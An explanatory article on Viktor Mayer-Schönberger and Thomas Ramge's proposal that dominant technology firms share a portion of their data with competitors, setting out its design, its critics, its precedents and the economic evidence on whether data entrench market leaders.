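# Viktor Mayer-Schönberger's proposal to make dominant technology firms share data with competitors

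## Why did Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge think data would entrench the largest firms?

The progressive data-sharing mandate is a proposed competition rule for digital markets. It would require any firm above a set market share to give competitors access to part of the data it collects, and that part would grow with its market share. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Thomas Ramge proposed it in 2018 to curb the dominance of companies such as Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple without breaking them up.

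Mayer-Schönberger is an Austrian legal scholar and former software entrepreneur. He taught at Harvard's Kennedy School for a decade and moved in 2010 to Oxford, where, according to Keble College, he is Professor of Internet Governance and Regulation. Ramge is a German journalist who has written more than a dozen books, many of them on technology and business. Their joint book, *Reinventing Capitalism in the Age of Big Data*, appeared in English in 2018. The German original, *Das Digital*, was published in 2017, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's profile *Dr. phil. Thomas Ramge*. They addressed the book's policy proposal to legislators in *A Big Choice for Big Tech*, an essay for the September/October 2018 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. Mayer-Schönberger set out the economics more carefully in *Regulating the Feedback Effect*, a 2020 chapter that he wrote alone.

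Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge spend most of the book predicting that rich data will displace money as the main means by which buyers and sellers find each other, and that markets will then outdo big hierarchical companies. In *Why Big Data Could Create Big Problems in the Stock Market*, a review for *Fortune*, Morris (2018) picked out the exception they make for companies that use data to improve their products. These companies win more customers and so more data, until nobody can compete with them. The proposed data-sharing mandate is aimed at those companies.

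### How a product learns from its users

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote, while a machine-learning system derives its rules from statistical patterns in examples and revises those rules as new examples arrive. If someone types "accomodation" into a search box and then retypes it as "accommodation", the correction pairs a mistake with what the person meant. With enough of these pairs, a system can estimate which word most people mean by a given string of letters, without anyone having to list the possible errors in advance. Rare errors turn up only in a very large number of searches. Mayer-Schönberger (2025) opens *Why Data Should Be Shared*, his most recent statement of the case, with this example: Google trained its spell-checker some 20 years ago on its users' typing errors, and no competitor had a comparable supply.

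Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge use the term "feedback data" for clicks, purchases, corrections and anything else that reveals how a person responded to a service. Amazon's recommendation engine improves with each interaction on its website. When a user lets Apple's Siri act on its interpretation of a request, the speech recogniser gains another confirmed example. They call software that recommends or filters choices a "decision assistant", and cite a report that a third of Amazon's retail sales follow from its assistant's recommendations.

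Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge start from two older ideas in economics. The scale effect is the fall in cost per unit as a firm produces or sells more. Ford, for example, kept lowering the cost of the Model T for years as sales rose. The network effect is the rise in a service's value to each user as others join. It helped consolidate telephone companies in the early twentieth century and later helped Facebook. Both effects favour firms that are already large. Mayer-Schönberger argues that they would have crippled markets by now if nothing had counteracted them.

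Innovation worked against the largest firms. Mayer-Schönberger takes this idea from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who held that new products and methods let newcomers displace established firms. Anyone can come up with a new idea, so no established firm could control the supply. Digital markets seemed to bear this out. Facebook displaced MySpace, Google displaced Yahoo, and a start-up could rent its computers instead of buying them, as Twitter did until 2010.

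In his view, innovation once offset the advantage of size, but machine learning makes it add to that advantage, because improvements increasingly come from analyzing data and less often from people's ideas. The most important data for a decision assistant are feedback data, which the firms with the most users hold. Through the feedback effect, more use yields more data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more use. Li's (2018) *Book review*, in the law journal *SCRIPTed*, quotes the book's distinction between three forces: scale lowers cost, networks expand utility, and feedback "improves the product".

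Mayer-Schönberger argues that even the best AI company will falter without data. He does not claim that data alone are enough, and notes that companies leave most of what they collect unused and that some will fail because they lack skill.

He also anticipates the objection that concentrated industries, such as chip manufacturing, can innovate well. He answers that much of the progress in chips came from design and tooling, where entry is cheaper. In the 2025 essay he adds, citing the economist Ufuk Akcigit, that dominant companies often lose interest in innovating and turn to protecting their market share. This is in slight tension with the 2020 chapter, which describes the data-rich giants as the most innovative firms. Both can be true if a large stock of data lets a company stay ahead without much effort, but then the public loses more from its dominance than the 2020 chapter suggests.

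The *Foreign Affairs* essay mentions only in passing that learning algorithms yield diminishing returns for each new data point. Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge use this to argue for sharing, since Amazon would gain little from its rivals' data while the rivals would gain a lot from Amazon's. But diminishing returns also limit the entrenchment. If the ten-millionth product rating adds almost nothing, a competitor with a tenth of the leader's ratings may already offer recommendations that are nearly as good. The leader is safe only where rivals have too little data to reach the point where more adds little, which is more plausible for rare search queries than for common ones. The history in the chapter raises a related doubt, because MySpace had more users than Facebook, and presumably more data about them, before it lost to Facebook. The argument therefore depends on machine learning having changed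 the competition since then, which economists have since tried to measure.

### One assistant for everybody

Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge have a second worry, which does not depend on the first. If nearly everyone in a market relies on the same decision assistant, a hidden error in it reaches nearly everyone at once. Mayer-Schönberger compares this to discovering that your car has a faulty brake and that every other car has the same one. In an ordinary market, a buyer who misjudges a product hurts only himself, because other buyers judge separately. A fault in the recommendations of a big app store could lead hundreds of millions of people to download software that they do not need or that harms them. The company would suffer too, since its business depends on the same assistant. He expects companies to run the risk anyway, because the danger of losing to a competitor is immediate while that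 of a systemic fault is remote.

In their *Foreign Affairs* essay, Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge argue that a market like Amazon's is closer to a planned economy than to a decentralised one, whatever the company intends. They concede that buyers still decide for themselves, but one company holds all the information about preferences and transactions, and it decides which options people see and in what order.

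The mechanism is plausible, but Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge illustrate it with hypothetical failures. The real case they cite is the European Commission's 2017 fine of 2.4 billion euros on Google for distorting search results to favour its own shopping service. Google was exploiting its control of a market and was punished under a conduct rule, so the case is weak evidence that an innocent error could bring a market down. The worry does have one advantage over the feedback argument, because a single assistant would be a risk even if its owner had won its users through luck or marketing rather than data.

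### The remedies they turned down

Conduct rules, the standard tool of competition law, punish a firm for how it uses its power, such as by fixing prices or tying one product to another. A company that learns from its own customers' clicks does none of this, so Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge conclude that there is no violation to punish. If regulators instead restricted what companies may learn from their data, they would remove the advantage but also prevent useful improvements.

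Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge raise the same objection to tighter privacy law. If the giants held less data, markets might fragment and become sturdier, but recommendations would get worse and shoppers would make poorer choices. They also don't expect much from giving people more control, because most Europeans click "OK" and accept a company's terms, even under the strongest privacy rules in the world. Their brief comment on taxes is that a tax takes money from the large firms, whereas a company that shares data can keep using it. This is true, but it shows only that sharing burdens the giants less, and a government might want the revenue for other reasons.

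Data portability is the idea closest to their own proposal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people the right to obtain their personal data from one company and pass them to another. Li complained that the book did not align its data-sharing scheme with this right or address technical matters such as interoperability. Both later texts discuss portability but reject it as a remedy for concentration. Portability works only if a great many people use it, and each has little reason to. The data also identify the person, so anyone who moves them has to trust the recipient.

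Yet Mayer-Schönberger himself credits a right of this type, the right to keep one's phone number when changing operator, with increasing competition. A subscriber who moves a number benefits directly by getting a cheaper contract, whereas someone who gives their shopping history to a new recommendation service barely improves it, and mostly for other people. The objection is therefore sound where a rival needs data from the whole market to train a system, but weaker where a rival needs only one customer's records to serve that customer, as with a bank account.

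In 2025 he also argued against legal ownership of data. Owners would have to negotiate licences, and large platforms can more easily afford the lawyers than individuals or start-ups can. Less data might also circulate.

The remaining remedy, breaking up the largest firms, had the most political support at the time. Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge give two reasons against it. First, each new company would have less data to learn from, so its products would be worse. If Amazon's recommendation tool became a separate company, for example, it would lose access to the marketplace's data, and competing tools would have no more data than before. Second, the forces that produced one giant would produce another. Mayer-Schönberger calls breakups blunt and doubts that they could be more than a temporary fix.

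The case for breaking up the largest firms is stronger than this suggests. In *Here's How We Can Break Up Big Tech*, the US senator Elizabeth Warren (2019) proposed to designate online marketplaces, exchanges and similar platforms with global revenue of $25 billion or more as "platform utilities", and to bar their owners from also owning businesses that trade on them. She would have separated Amazon Marketplace from Amazon Basics, the company's own brand, and undone mergers such as Facebook's with Instagram and WhatsApp. She wanted to end a conflict of interest in which, she wrote, Amazon copies the goods of small sellers on its marketplace and then sells its own version.

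The objection about lost data largely does not apply to Warren's plan. A marketplace would lose its house brand but could keep its transaction records and recommendation engine. Sharing data would not remove the conflict of interest. Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge complain that Amazon pushes its own products and that Apple can ban a competitor from its App Store. They hope that independent assistants will guide customers elsewhere, but an assistant cannot install an app that Apple has removed. The two plans also conflict on one point, because Warren would have forbidden platform utilities to share data with third parties.

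Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, made the broader case in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018). According to Kirkus Reviews, he would break up Amazon and Google as the United States once broke up Standard Oil. He told ProMarket, a blog on competition policy, that antitrust law is fundamentally a constitutional check on private power, and that a focus on consumer prices overlooks people's interests as workers and citizens. He saw no strong evidence that users gain from one company owning the major social networks. His practical concern about commitments on conduct also bears on any data-sharing duty. He said that officials must supervise such commitments for years and that the offices that inherit the job are usually short of staff, whereas a separation is "self-executing".

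Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge's stronger reply to the case for breakups is that concentration would return. That forecast depends on how strong the feedback effect is. If it is weak, a separated WhatsApp might remain competitive with Facebook for a long time. A breakup alone would not last if the effect is strong, but that is as much a reason to combine it with data sharing as to avoid it.

### Morozov's objections

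The most thorough attack on the book came from the left. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, reviewed it in *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data*, published in New Left Review in 2019. The title refers to a dispute that began in the 1920s over whether a socialist economy could plan production without market prices, which Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises said it could not.

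Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge treat price as a crude summary that reduces everything buyers and sellers know and want to one number. They argue that data can now carry the detail this leaves out. They attribute the idea of price as a summary to Hayek, but Morozov says they have misread him. For Hayek, the price system works because people need to know so little. A buyer of tin can respond to a higher price without learning what caused it. Other knowledge, about quality and reputation for example, has always reached people through separate channels such as advertising and the press. On this reading, online ratings improve an old channel that works alongside prices, and the book is wrong to present prices and data as alternatives.

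Morozov is harsher about Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge's suggestion that the word "capitalism" may soon be out of date. They equate capitalism with the power of those who hold money, so they see it receding when data matter more than money. Morozov replies that Marx was writing about the accumulation of capital under the pressure of competition, which data-driven lenders face just as banks do. He points to banks' own spending on technology, which is $11 billion a year at JP Morgan, and to established firms' habit of buying their younger challengers.

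A reader could accept all of this and still favour the mandate, because the feedback effect requires only that products improve with use and that one firm has most of the users. It does not depend on data replacing prices or capitalism ending. Morozov discusses the mandate in a few sentences, as a variation on the "New Deal on Data". He traces that term to a 2009 paper presented at Davos and uses it for schemes that would let individuals own and trade the data they produce. The label fits the mandate poorly, since a duty to share data would not give individuals property rights in it.

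Two of Morozov's remarks bear on the proposal. First, he treats it as normal that newcomers with cheaper technology invade an industry and are later challenged themselves. If this also holds for data-rich firms, it is a reason to doubt that their dominance will be permanent. Second, he says the book's "one indisputable contribution" is identifying feedback data as a site of future political battles, but he argues that ownership of the "feedback infrastructure", the systems that generate and collect the data, matters at least as much as ownership of the data. Under a sharing mandate, Amazon would still run its marketplace and decide what to record there, and its competitors would learn from whatever it had chosen to measure. Morozov wants to take that infrastructure out of private hands altogether, while Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge want more companies to compete using the data it produces.

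## How would the mandate work, and is the design sound?

Mayer-Schönberger describes his proposal as an expansion of earlier work by Jens Prüfer, an economist at Tilburg University. Prüfer and his colleagues had argued that competing search engines should share records of their users' behaviour. Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge added the sliding scale, under which a company's duty to share grows with its market share.

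### The rules

Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge would apply the mandate to any company that systematically collects and analyses data and holds more than a set share of its market, which they suggest should be 10 percent. These companies would have to give others in the same market access to their data. The mandate would start with online markets and eventually cover the whole economy. They think either the United States or the EU could act alone, because each market is too important for the large firms to abandon.

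The proposal includes no formula for how much data firms would have to share. Mayer-Schönberger told MIT Technology Review that the amount was one of the details still to be settled. He suggested "up to 3 to 5 percent", which he called a back-of-the-envelope calculation. In *Progress?*, a later interview for Bocconi University, he told Clark that "5% or 10%" would give small companies enough training data. This was roughly double his earlier estimate, and he offered no calculation for either.

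The company would draw the shared records at random, so that it could not hand over only the useless ones. It would remove personal identifiers and add metadata describing what kind of information the data contain and where they came from. Random selection also serves the proposal's second aim, which is to avoid having everybody use the same assistant, because competitors that train on different samples are less likely to make the same mistakes.

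Recipients would collect the data through an application programming interface (API), a standard connection that lets one company's software request data from another's. They could not pass the data on to third parties. This ban matters because recipients could otherwise combine their samples. If 25 recipients each drew a separate random 4 percent of a company's records and pooled them, they would hold about 64 percent of the total.

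The regulator would only measure market shares and force companies to open access if they refused. The data would flow directly between companies.

The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge. In this example, the market has 1 billion records, and each company's share of them matches its market share. A company above the threshold shares a percentage of its records equal to one-tenth of its market share. Other small companies hold the remaining quarter of the market.

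| Company | Market share | Records held | Rate | Records shared | Records received | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 400 million | 4% | 16 million | 9 million | 2.25% |
| B | 30% | 300 million | 3% | 9 million | 16 million | 5.3% |
| C | 5% | 50 million | none | none | 25 million | 50% |

The large companies receive data from each other, as Mayer-Schönberger intends, but C gains far more in proportion. A had 8 times as many records as C before sharing and has about 5.5 times as many afterwards. A start-up with no records would also receive 25 million, and the leader would then have about 16 times as many.

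On these assumptions, the amount of data a company releases grows with the square of its market share, because both the percentage it must share and the amount it holds rise in proportion to its market share. A company with 20 percent of the market would release 4 million records, a quarter of what A releases. The duty therefore gets lighter as a market becomes more competitive.

### Which market, and whose share of it?

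Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge expect little trouble measuring market share, since competition authorities already do it. Prüfer, in *Competition Policy and Data Sharing on Data-driven Markets*, a study for Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, is less confident, because any definition of a market is laborious and easy to attack. He would begin with what a user is looking for, such as an answer to a search query, a hotel in Berlin or the route to that hotel. Advertising, which Google and Facebook both sell, would not be the relevant market, because users do not look for it.

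Prüfer calls the sliding scale ingenious but "unnecessarily cumbersome" because it requires precise estimates of changing market shares and checks that the records a company hands over are a fair sample of the whole. He proposes instead that a company share all of its raw user information if it is among the top three in its industry and serves at least 20 percent of users, and otherwise share nothing. He applies this rule to American search engines between 2003 and 2010 and finds that Google would have had to share throughout, Yahoo until 2008 and Microsoft's MSN only in 2004. He thinks this might have kept the market from tipping to Google.

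His rule removes the sampling problem. His complaint about precision is weaker, because an error of one percentage point would lower A's rate in the example only from 4 percent to 3.9 percent. Under his rule, the same error could decide whether a company with about 20 percent of the users shares everything or nothing. Few companies are likely to be near 20 percent in a market that one firm already dominates, but the error would matter in markets that no firm dominates yet.

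The two proposals also differ in which industries they cover. In the economic model that Prüfer built with Christoph Schottmüller, sharing is clearly beneficial only where user information greatly reduces the cost of innovation. He would therefore test each industry first. Researchers could experimentally withhold some user information from a service and see whether people notice the lower quality and consider leaving. They would also need to find out whether higher quality attracts more users, and so more information. Prüfer admits these tests would be neither easy nor quick.

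Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge include no such test. Once their mandate reached beyond online markets, a supermarket chain with 12 percent of its market and a loyalty card would have to share its data, whether or not the data gave it any lasting advantage. Bertschek, Bonin and colleagues (2021), in *Entwicklung eines Konzepts zur Datenallmende*, a study for the German labour ministry on a "data commons", also prefer data sharing in selected markets to a general duty to share. They think the net benefit cannot be calculated in advance and recommend trials, for example with transport or energy data.

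Some data are useful in several markets, which makes it harder to decide who should receive them. Mayer-Schönberger's example is Google's Street View cars, which record images, road geometry and Wi-Fi signals. The data improve Google's maps, location services on Android phones and Waymo's self-driving cars. A duty to share only with companies "in the same market" could exclude a small developer of self-driving cars that needs the data as much as a rival map service does. Prüfer would give access to anyone who can explain how the data would help them serve users. A start-up that reviews restaurants could then ask Google only for relevant user information. Bertschek and colleagues would drop this condition, because it is hard to find an examiner who knows the market and has no stake in it. They would ask applicants only to show that they are competent to handle and protect the data.

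### Is a few percent enough?

A random sample preserves common patterns much better than rare ones. If a misspelling appears 50 times in a large company's records, a 4 percent sample will contain it about twice. A large company's advantage is also most plausible for rare queries, so the sample has the fewest examples of the queries for which small rivals need the most help.

Mayer-Schönberger replies that a small company can combine samples from several large ones. The mixture might be more varied, and so more useful, than any single company's data. This works in the example above, where C receives data from both A and B. But in internet search, Google handles about nine out of ten queries, so there is almost no second source to add.

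The proposal also does not specify whether a company would randomly sample individual records or users. A recommendation system learns from the order in which one person makes choices, and sampling individual clicks would lose that order. Including all the records of each sampled user would preserve it, but would make those people easier to identify.

### Can the data be traced back to people?

Removing "obvious personal identifiers" would protect users less well than Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge believed in 2018. A list of purchases with times and places can identify a person even without a name, if someone matches it with another set of data. Bertschek and colleagues warn that the danger grows when recipients merge data from several sources, which is how Mayer-Schönberger expects small companies to make up for the limited size of each sample.

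He gives a fuller defence in his 2020 chapter. He argues that many data are not about people, such as measurements of vibration in a jet engine, and that new methods in cryptography make it easier to protect the rest. The first point does not apply to clicks and purchases, the feedback data he most wants companies to share. His main example of the second is fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer perform calculations on data that remain encrypted. It hides records from the people who use them, but does not anonymise them so that a company can safely hand them out.

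Frederick Richter, who heads Germany's federal foundation for data protection, assessed the German Social Democrats' version of the idea in *Daten für alle (?)* (2020). He asked how long anonymous data will stay anonymous as computing power grows, and what should happen if data that were harmless when they left one company become traceable once another company holds them. The Social Democrats wanted the company that shares the data to ensure that nobody could ever identify the people behind the data. Richter thought this would be a considerable task even for a dominant company.

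Prüfer would make re-identification illegal and put a trustee, such as a data-protection authority, between the companies. The trustee could anonymise the data before release. It could also keep the data on a closed server, where competitors would train their algorithms and take away only the results. A 2019 Finnish law sets up a similar system for health and social data. The closed server is the strongest answer to the privacy objection, and it would also let competitors learn from complete user histories. Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge would have to give up direct access between companies to adopt it.

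Mayer-Schönberger told MIT Technology Review that the mandate "isn't solving privacy issues", though it could help people who want more privacy. He said search engines that collect less about their users had existed for years but gave poor results because they lacked training data.

### Would companies still collect data, and who would pay?

A company has less reason to gather, prepare and protect data that it must share. Mayer-Schönberger answers that rivals would receive only a sample and that the company could still use all of its data. Prüfer, who wants the largest companies to share all their user information, argues instead that they would keep recording it because it is a by-product of running a service and costs almost nothing to record. He would exempt processed data and algorithms, because companies would spend less on developing them if competitors could take the results.

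This reply does not fully answer the objection, because recording a click may cost nothing but attracting the user who makes it costs money. *Should tech giants be forced to share data?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026) describes research by Andrew Rhodes, Jidong Zhou and Junjie Zhou on a company with many connected products that competes with specialists in each market. They found that a duty to share weakens the company's motive for gathering data, so its innovation slows and its customers may have to pay more. The specialists innovate more but also charge more. Consumers gain if the specialists are good at innovating, and lose if companies compete only on price.

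The effect would presumably be smaller if companies shared only 4 percent, but so would the benefit. The study also supports Mayer-Schönberger on one point, because it found that sharing generally served consumers better than stopping a company from combining data across its products, a restriction Rhodes considers similar in effect to a breakup.

Rhodes would have the recipients pay, since a company that earns money from its data has a reason to keep prices low and collect more. Prüfer would set the price at what it cost the company to obtain the information, which he puts at zero because the information is a by-product of the service. Bertschek and colleagues note that someone must still pay for common formats, storage, security and anonymisation. They prefer public money, because they fear that companies would spend too little on these things if they bore the costs, and that fees would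 exclude start-ups. They also worry that the costs would burden small companies most, but this does not apply where only the largest have to share. A government that wants to limit Google's power would also find it hard to justify using taxes to cover Google's expenses.

With a 10 percent threshold, a start-up that invents a new kind of service would have to share data at the highest rate at once, because it begins with 100 percent of its market. As a remedy, Bertschek and colleagues consider a period of exclusive use, as with a patent, but concede that it would be hard to decide which data belong to which innovation. They also concede that if the law exempted young companies instead, large ones could set up subsidiaries to qualify.

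Trade secrets raise a similar problem of where to draw the line. Richter notes that the Social Democrats' version exempted them. But companies usually treat the data they hold as trade secrets, so a broad exemption would leave little to share. Prüfer's limit to raw user information is more workable, because it depends on how the data arose, not on what the company calls them. Still, even raw records can reveal something about a company's methods. A search log lists the results the engine returned, and a competitor with enough of these lists could learn to imitate the ranking.

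### Can the regulator stay out of it?

Mayer-Schönberger wants to keep the regulator out of the exchange to avoid delay. Prüfer considers direct connections between companies impractical, because an industry might have three companies that supply data and hundreds that receive it, and the dominant company has strong reasons to obstruct the exchange. Bertschek and colleagues add that the dominant company could falsify its data or leave some out. Outsiders do not know what data a company holds, and officials could make only spot checks, so the fines would have to be very high.

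Random selection does not solve this, since the company draws the sample itself. Mayer-Schönberger suggested a public directory in which companies list the kinds of data they hold. Competitors would then know what to ask for, but someone would still have to check the entries and the samples.

Prüfer proposes a European Data Sharing Authority to define markets, test them, approve recipients and run or closely monitor the exchange. *Governance of Data Sharing*, a later paper by Prüfer and Graef, sets out several ways to divide this work. In one, a European agency would investigate and enforce, while national competition authorities would make the decisions. Prüfer's authority would be slower and more expensive than the light supervision Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge have in mind, but it is hard to see who else would detect a biased sample.

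### The precedents

Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge argue that governments have already made this kind of rule work. Their closest example is ITA Software, a supplier of airline reservation technology that Google bought in 2011. The US Justice Department required Google to keep offering ITA's travel data to others, including Microsoft, which Google did through an API. This shows that direct access between competitors is technically possible, but the order covered one well-defined set of data and lasted only five years. In his interview with Clark, Mayer-Schönberger confirmed that Google ended access on the day the order expired.

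In Germany, large insurers must share some of their actuarial data with smaller ones to help them calculate risks. The purpose is very close to the mandate's, because a small insurer has too few customers to estimate rare losses on its own. Open banking is a weaker precedent, because EU law gives another company access to bank account data only if each customer agrees, and the authors themselves class this as data portability.

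Mayer-Schönberger later also cited the 1950s antitrust settlement that made AT&T license its patents, including those on the transistor, to American companies for free. He credits it with starting Silicon Valley. The settlement is good evidence that opening a monopolist's knowledge can help newcomers. However, patents are published documents that contain no customer's personal history, and AT&T did not have to supply new material every day. None of these cases combined a sliding scale with a continuous supply of data about people.

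### From market shares to access for all

The sliding scale has become less prominent in Mayer-Schönberger's work since the 2020 chapter. Bertschek and colleagues report that he and Ramge called that year for a European regulation on data use. It would require companies active in Europe to share some of their data, in anonymised form, with any company that asked. The aim had widened from restoring competition to spreading innovation through the whole economy.

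Their book *Access Rules* (2022) continued in this direction. *Opening the Gates*, a review of the book in Georgetown Public Policy Review, lists three features of the new mandate. It covers all data that are not legally confidential. Only large companies must share their data, but small ones must give something back if they request data. A company that breaks the rules is removed from the "data ecosystem". Mayer-Schönberger told Clark that the duty should begin at "a certain threshold of size" and that access should be open to anyone who wants it.

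Two of these changes weaken the original design. The new rule would make C, which shared nothing in the example, contribute data too, and this adds costs for the companies the mandate is meant to help. If removal means only losing other companies' data, it is a poor threat, because A would lose 9 million records it barely needs and would no longer have to release 16 million of its own. The high fines that Bertschek and colleagues propose would be a better deterrent.

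Timcke (2025), reviewing the book for the *International Journal of Communication*, complained that Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge stress the importance of detail but say too little about institutions that could resist the industry's influence. He also asked whether computing power has replaced data as the main barrier to competing in AI. Mayer-Schönberger's December 2025 article for the IMF contains a partial answer. He accepts that conventional companies often lack processing power and technical skill, but thinks their failure to see the value of using data matters more. This is a better explanation of why a manufacturer wastes its data than of why an AI start-up with plenty of ideas cannot catch up.

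In that article he calls for mandates on access to data, "especially nonpersonal data". Neither the article nor the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of his research, *Unlocking innovation through data access*, contains market-share tiers, a threshold or a percentage. The summary describes anonymised datasets that large companies share directly through standard APIs. Emphasising non-personal data avoids much of the privacy problem but also moves the proposal away from the problem it was originally meant to solve. Machine measurements could help an engineering company, but a new search engine needs to know what people clicked. He still supports sharing such data, since he cites with approval the EU's rules for large platforms and the order that Google share data with competitors.

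His statements in 2026 are more general. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026) urge regulators to accept "the constant need to observe, learn, and adjust". The abstract of his June conference talk, *AI's Data Rush and the Enclosure of Knowledge* (Henry Stewart Conferences, 2026), calls data AI's "real rocket fuel" and warns that companies are walling it off. The advice to learn and adjust would suit a mandate whose percentages began as guesses. A regulator could start with a low percentage, measure whether competitors' products improve, and then change the percentage. That regulator would need far more staff and expertise than the one Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge described in 2018, which only had to measure market shares and enforce access.

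## Does more data entrench a leader, and would sharing it help rivals?

The feedback effect can entrench a leader only if more data make its product noticeably better and users then choose the better product. Economists who have modelled this loop have reached opposite conclusions, and two recent experiments have measured parts of it in web search.

### Why a market might tip to one firm

Prüfer first proposed mandatory data sharing for search engines in 2012, with Cédric Argenton. Their model covered a single period, so it could not show whether a leader would keep investing once it had to share. Prüfer and Schottmüller extended the argument to many periods in *Competing with Big Data* (2021).

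In their model, two firms offer a free service and earn a fixed amount per user, for instance from advertising. If the services are equally good, each firm gets half the users. If one is better, its share rises in proportion to the gap, until it has everybody. The firms take turns to invest, and raising quality by an amount x costs a firm

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where D is its share of users in the previous period, γ is the general difficulty of innovating and α is the importance of user data. The second term is zero for a firm that had all the users. If α is 0.4, a first small improvement costs 0.08 per unit of quality for a firm with 80 percent of users and 0.32 for its rival.

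More user data lets the leader improve its product at lower cost. The improvement attracts more users, and their data makes the next one cheaper still. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that, given enough time, the market tips to one firm from almost any starting point. With α at 0.4, γ at 1 and 30 periods, their formula implies that less than 7 percent of the possible starting gaps in quality allow both firms to keep some users throughout.

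Once the market has tipped toward one firm, the smaller firm stops investing because the leader could match any improvement at lower cost. The leader then has little reason to invest either. A newcomer with equally good technology could win only by taking more than half the market with its first product. Prüfer infers that even splitting a search engine into two identical companies would fail, because only one could keep the old web address, and that company's small head start would grow.

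If both firms can use all the data, the second term disappears for both. Having more users no longer makes innovation cheaper, so the two can go on competing. Prüfer and Schottmüller still find that sharing could raise or lower overall welfare, because two active firms may duplicate each other's spending. In their simulations, sharing raises welfare when α is high.

The result depends on quality having no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that if there were a limit, the leader would improve more slowly as it neared that limit, and a rival that kept some users could catch up.

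A second assumption in the formula, that the last million records are worth as much as the first million, matters more for Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge. It means that sharing a small sample achieves almost nothing. Suppose the leader has 90 percent of users and gives its rival 4 percent of its records. The rival's first improvement would cost about 0.35 instead of 0.36, while the leader's would still cost 0.04. The model supports Prüfer's plan to share everything. Sharing a few percent can be enough only if the first records are worth far more than later ones.

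### What changes when firms can pay for users

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, are less worried about leaders with a lot of data because the firms in their model can set prices. A challenger with less data but more to gain from learning can sell below cost to attract customers and recover the loss later. In their basic model, the firm that would create the most value over time wins, even if it starts behind. Customers may still do badly, since a leader that pulls further ahead has less need to offer them a good deal.

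Hagiu and Wright also found that a duty to share can hurt consumers. A challenger that expects to receive the leader's data has less reason to cut prices now to win customers, which lets the leader charge more. If the challenger is sure to get the data after one period, it stops subsidising customers altogether. Consumers lose overall when the challenger's product is good enough, leaving data aside, that the challenger would otherwise have offered large subsidies. Total welfare never falls in this version of the model, because the firms gain at least as much as consumers lose. The model assumes that the challenger receives all the leader's data, and a challenger would have less reason to wait for a 4 percent sample.

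The two models give different results mainly because of prices. Hagiu and Wright note that if every price had to be zero, people would choose whatever is best today, and the more valuable firm could lose. Search is close to this case. Hagiu and Wright also think Google probably benefits from true network effects, because a search engine learns both from everyone and from each user's own history. Users whose search engine has learned their habits lose something by leaving, so they have reason to pick the engine they expect others to keep improving. Prüfer and Schottmüller's model therefore fits search better, while Hagiu and Wright's fits products that people pay for or that investors are willing to subsidise for years.

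Hagiu and Wright (2021) argue in *Data-enabled learning*, a shorter article for policymakers, that data usually protect a leader less than ordinary network effects do. A challenger can buy data or write a better algorithm, but it cannot buy the friends who keep a user on the leader's network. They say that in speech recognition, better AI and public datasets have removed most of the value of learning from a firm's own customers. That weakens Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge's example of Apple's Siri.

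Greg Taylor, an economist at Mayer-Schönberger's institute in Oxford, told PYMNTS in *Economists Challenge the ‘Data Equals Power’ Narrative* that the loop continues only if better data lead to better products. If a company uses data mainly to charge each customer as much as possible, people have no reason to join, and the loop stops. By this test, Google's records of which results people click are a better candidate for sharing than its advertising profiles.

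### Experiments on search data

An early study by Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found that search results did not get measurably worse when search engines kept their logs for less time. Part of the evidence was a policy change at Yahoo. Prüfer and Schottmüller reply that Yahoo had only made its logs harder to trace to individuals and still knew what its users as a whole had clicked. If they are right, anonymised logs keep much of their value, which would strengthen the case for sharing them.

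Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, including Prüfer, ran a more direct test with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, for *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025). In April 2020 Cliqz produced results for 5,000 queries at 12 levels of data, from all it had down to 0.1 percent, without changing its algorithm. More than 560 people then rated results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

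Cliqz's results for popular queries were about as good as Google's and stopped improving once it used about 20 percent of its data. Its results for rare queries were clearly worse than Google's, but they were still improving when Cliqz used all its data. Each of these rare queries came up about once a week, but together they made up 74 percent of searches.

Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because they did not retrain the algorithm on the smaller datasets, and retraining would probably have made the results worse. But they scaled down the number of recorded clicks on each link and rounded down, so a link with a single click vanished as soon as Cliqz withheld any data, which may exaggerate the harm to rare queries. The experiment only removed data, so it could not show how good Cliqz would have become with Google's data.

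They also describe a test at a smaller Chinese search engine that had been using the market leader's search suggestions. When it lost access, the rate at which people clicked on its suggestions fell by 4.6 percent. However, the leader had supplied finished suggestions, while the mandate would cover only raw records.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) examined whether data improve results and whether people respond. They recruited 2,354 desktop users in the United States and recorded their searches through a browser extension. They also obtained Bing's logs for 43,991 queries that were new to the search engine. People clicked the top result more often as searches for a query accumulated, but each doubling of the number of searches raised the click rate by only about the same small amount. From this they estimate that access to Google's data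 would raise the share of Bing searches with a click on the top result from 23.5 to 24.8 percent.

To test whether people care about search quality, the researchers paid Google users to try Bing and reversed the order of Bing's results for some of them. These users noticed the difference, but Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. In a sample of that size, a drop this small could be due to chance, although the true effect could be as large as 9 points.

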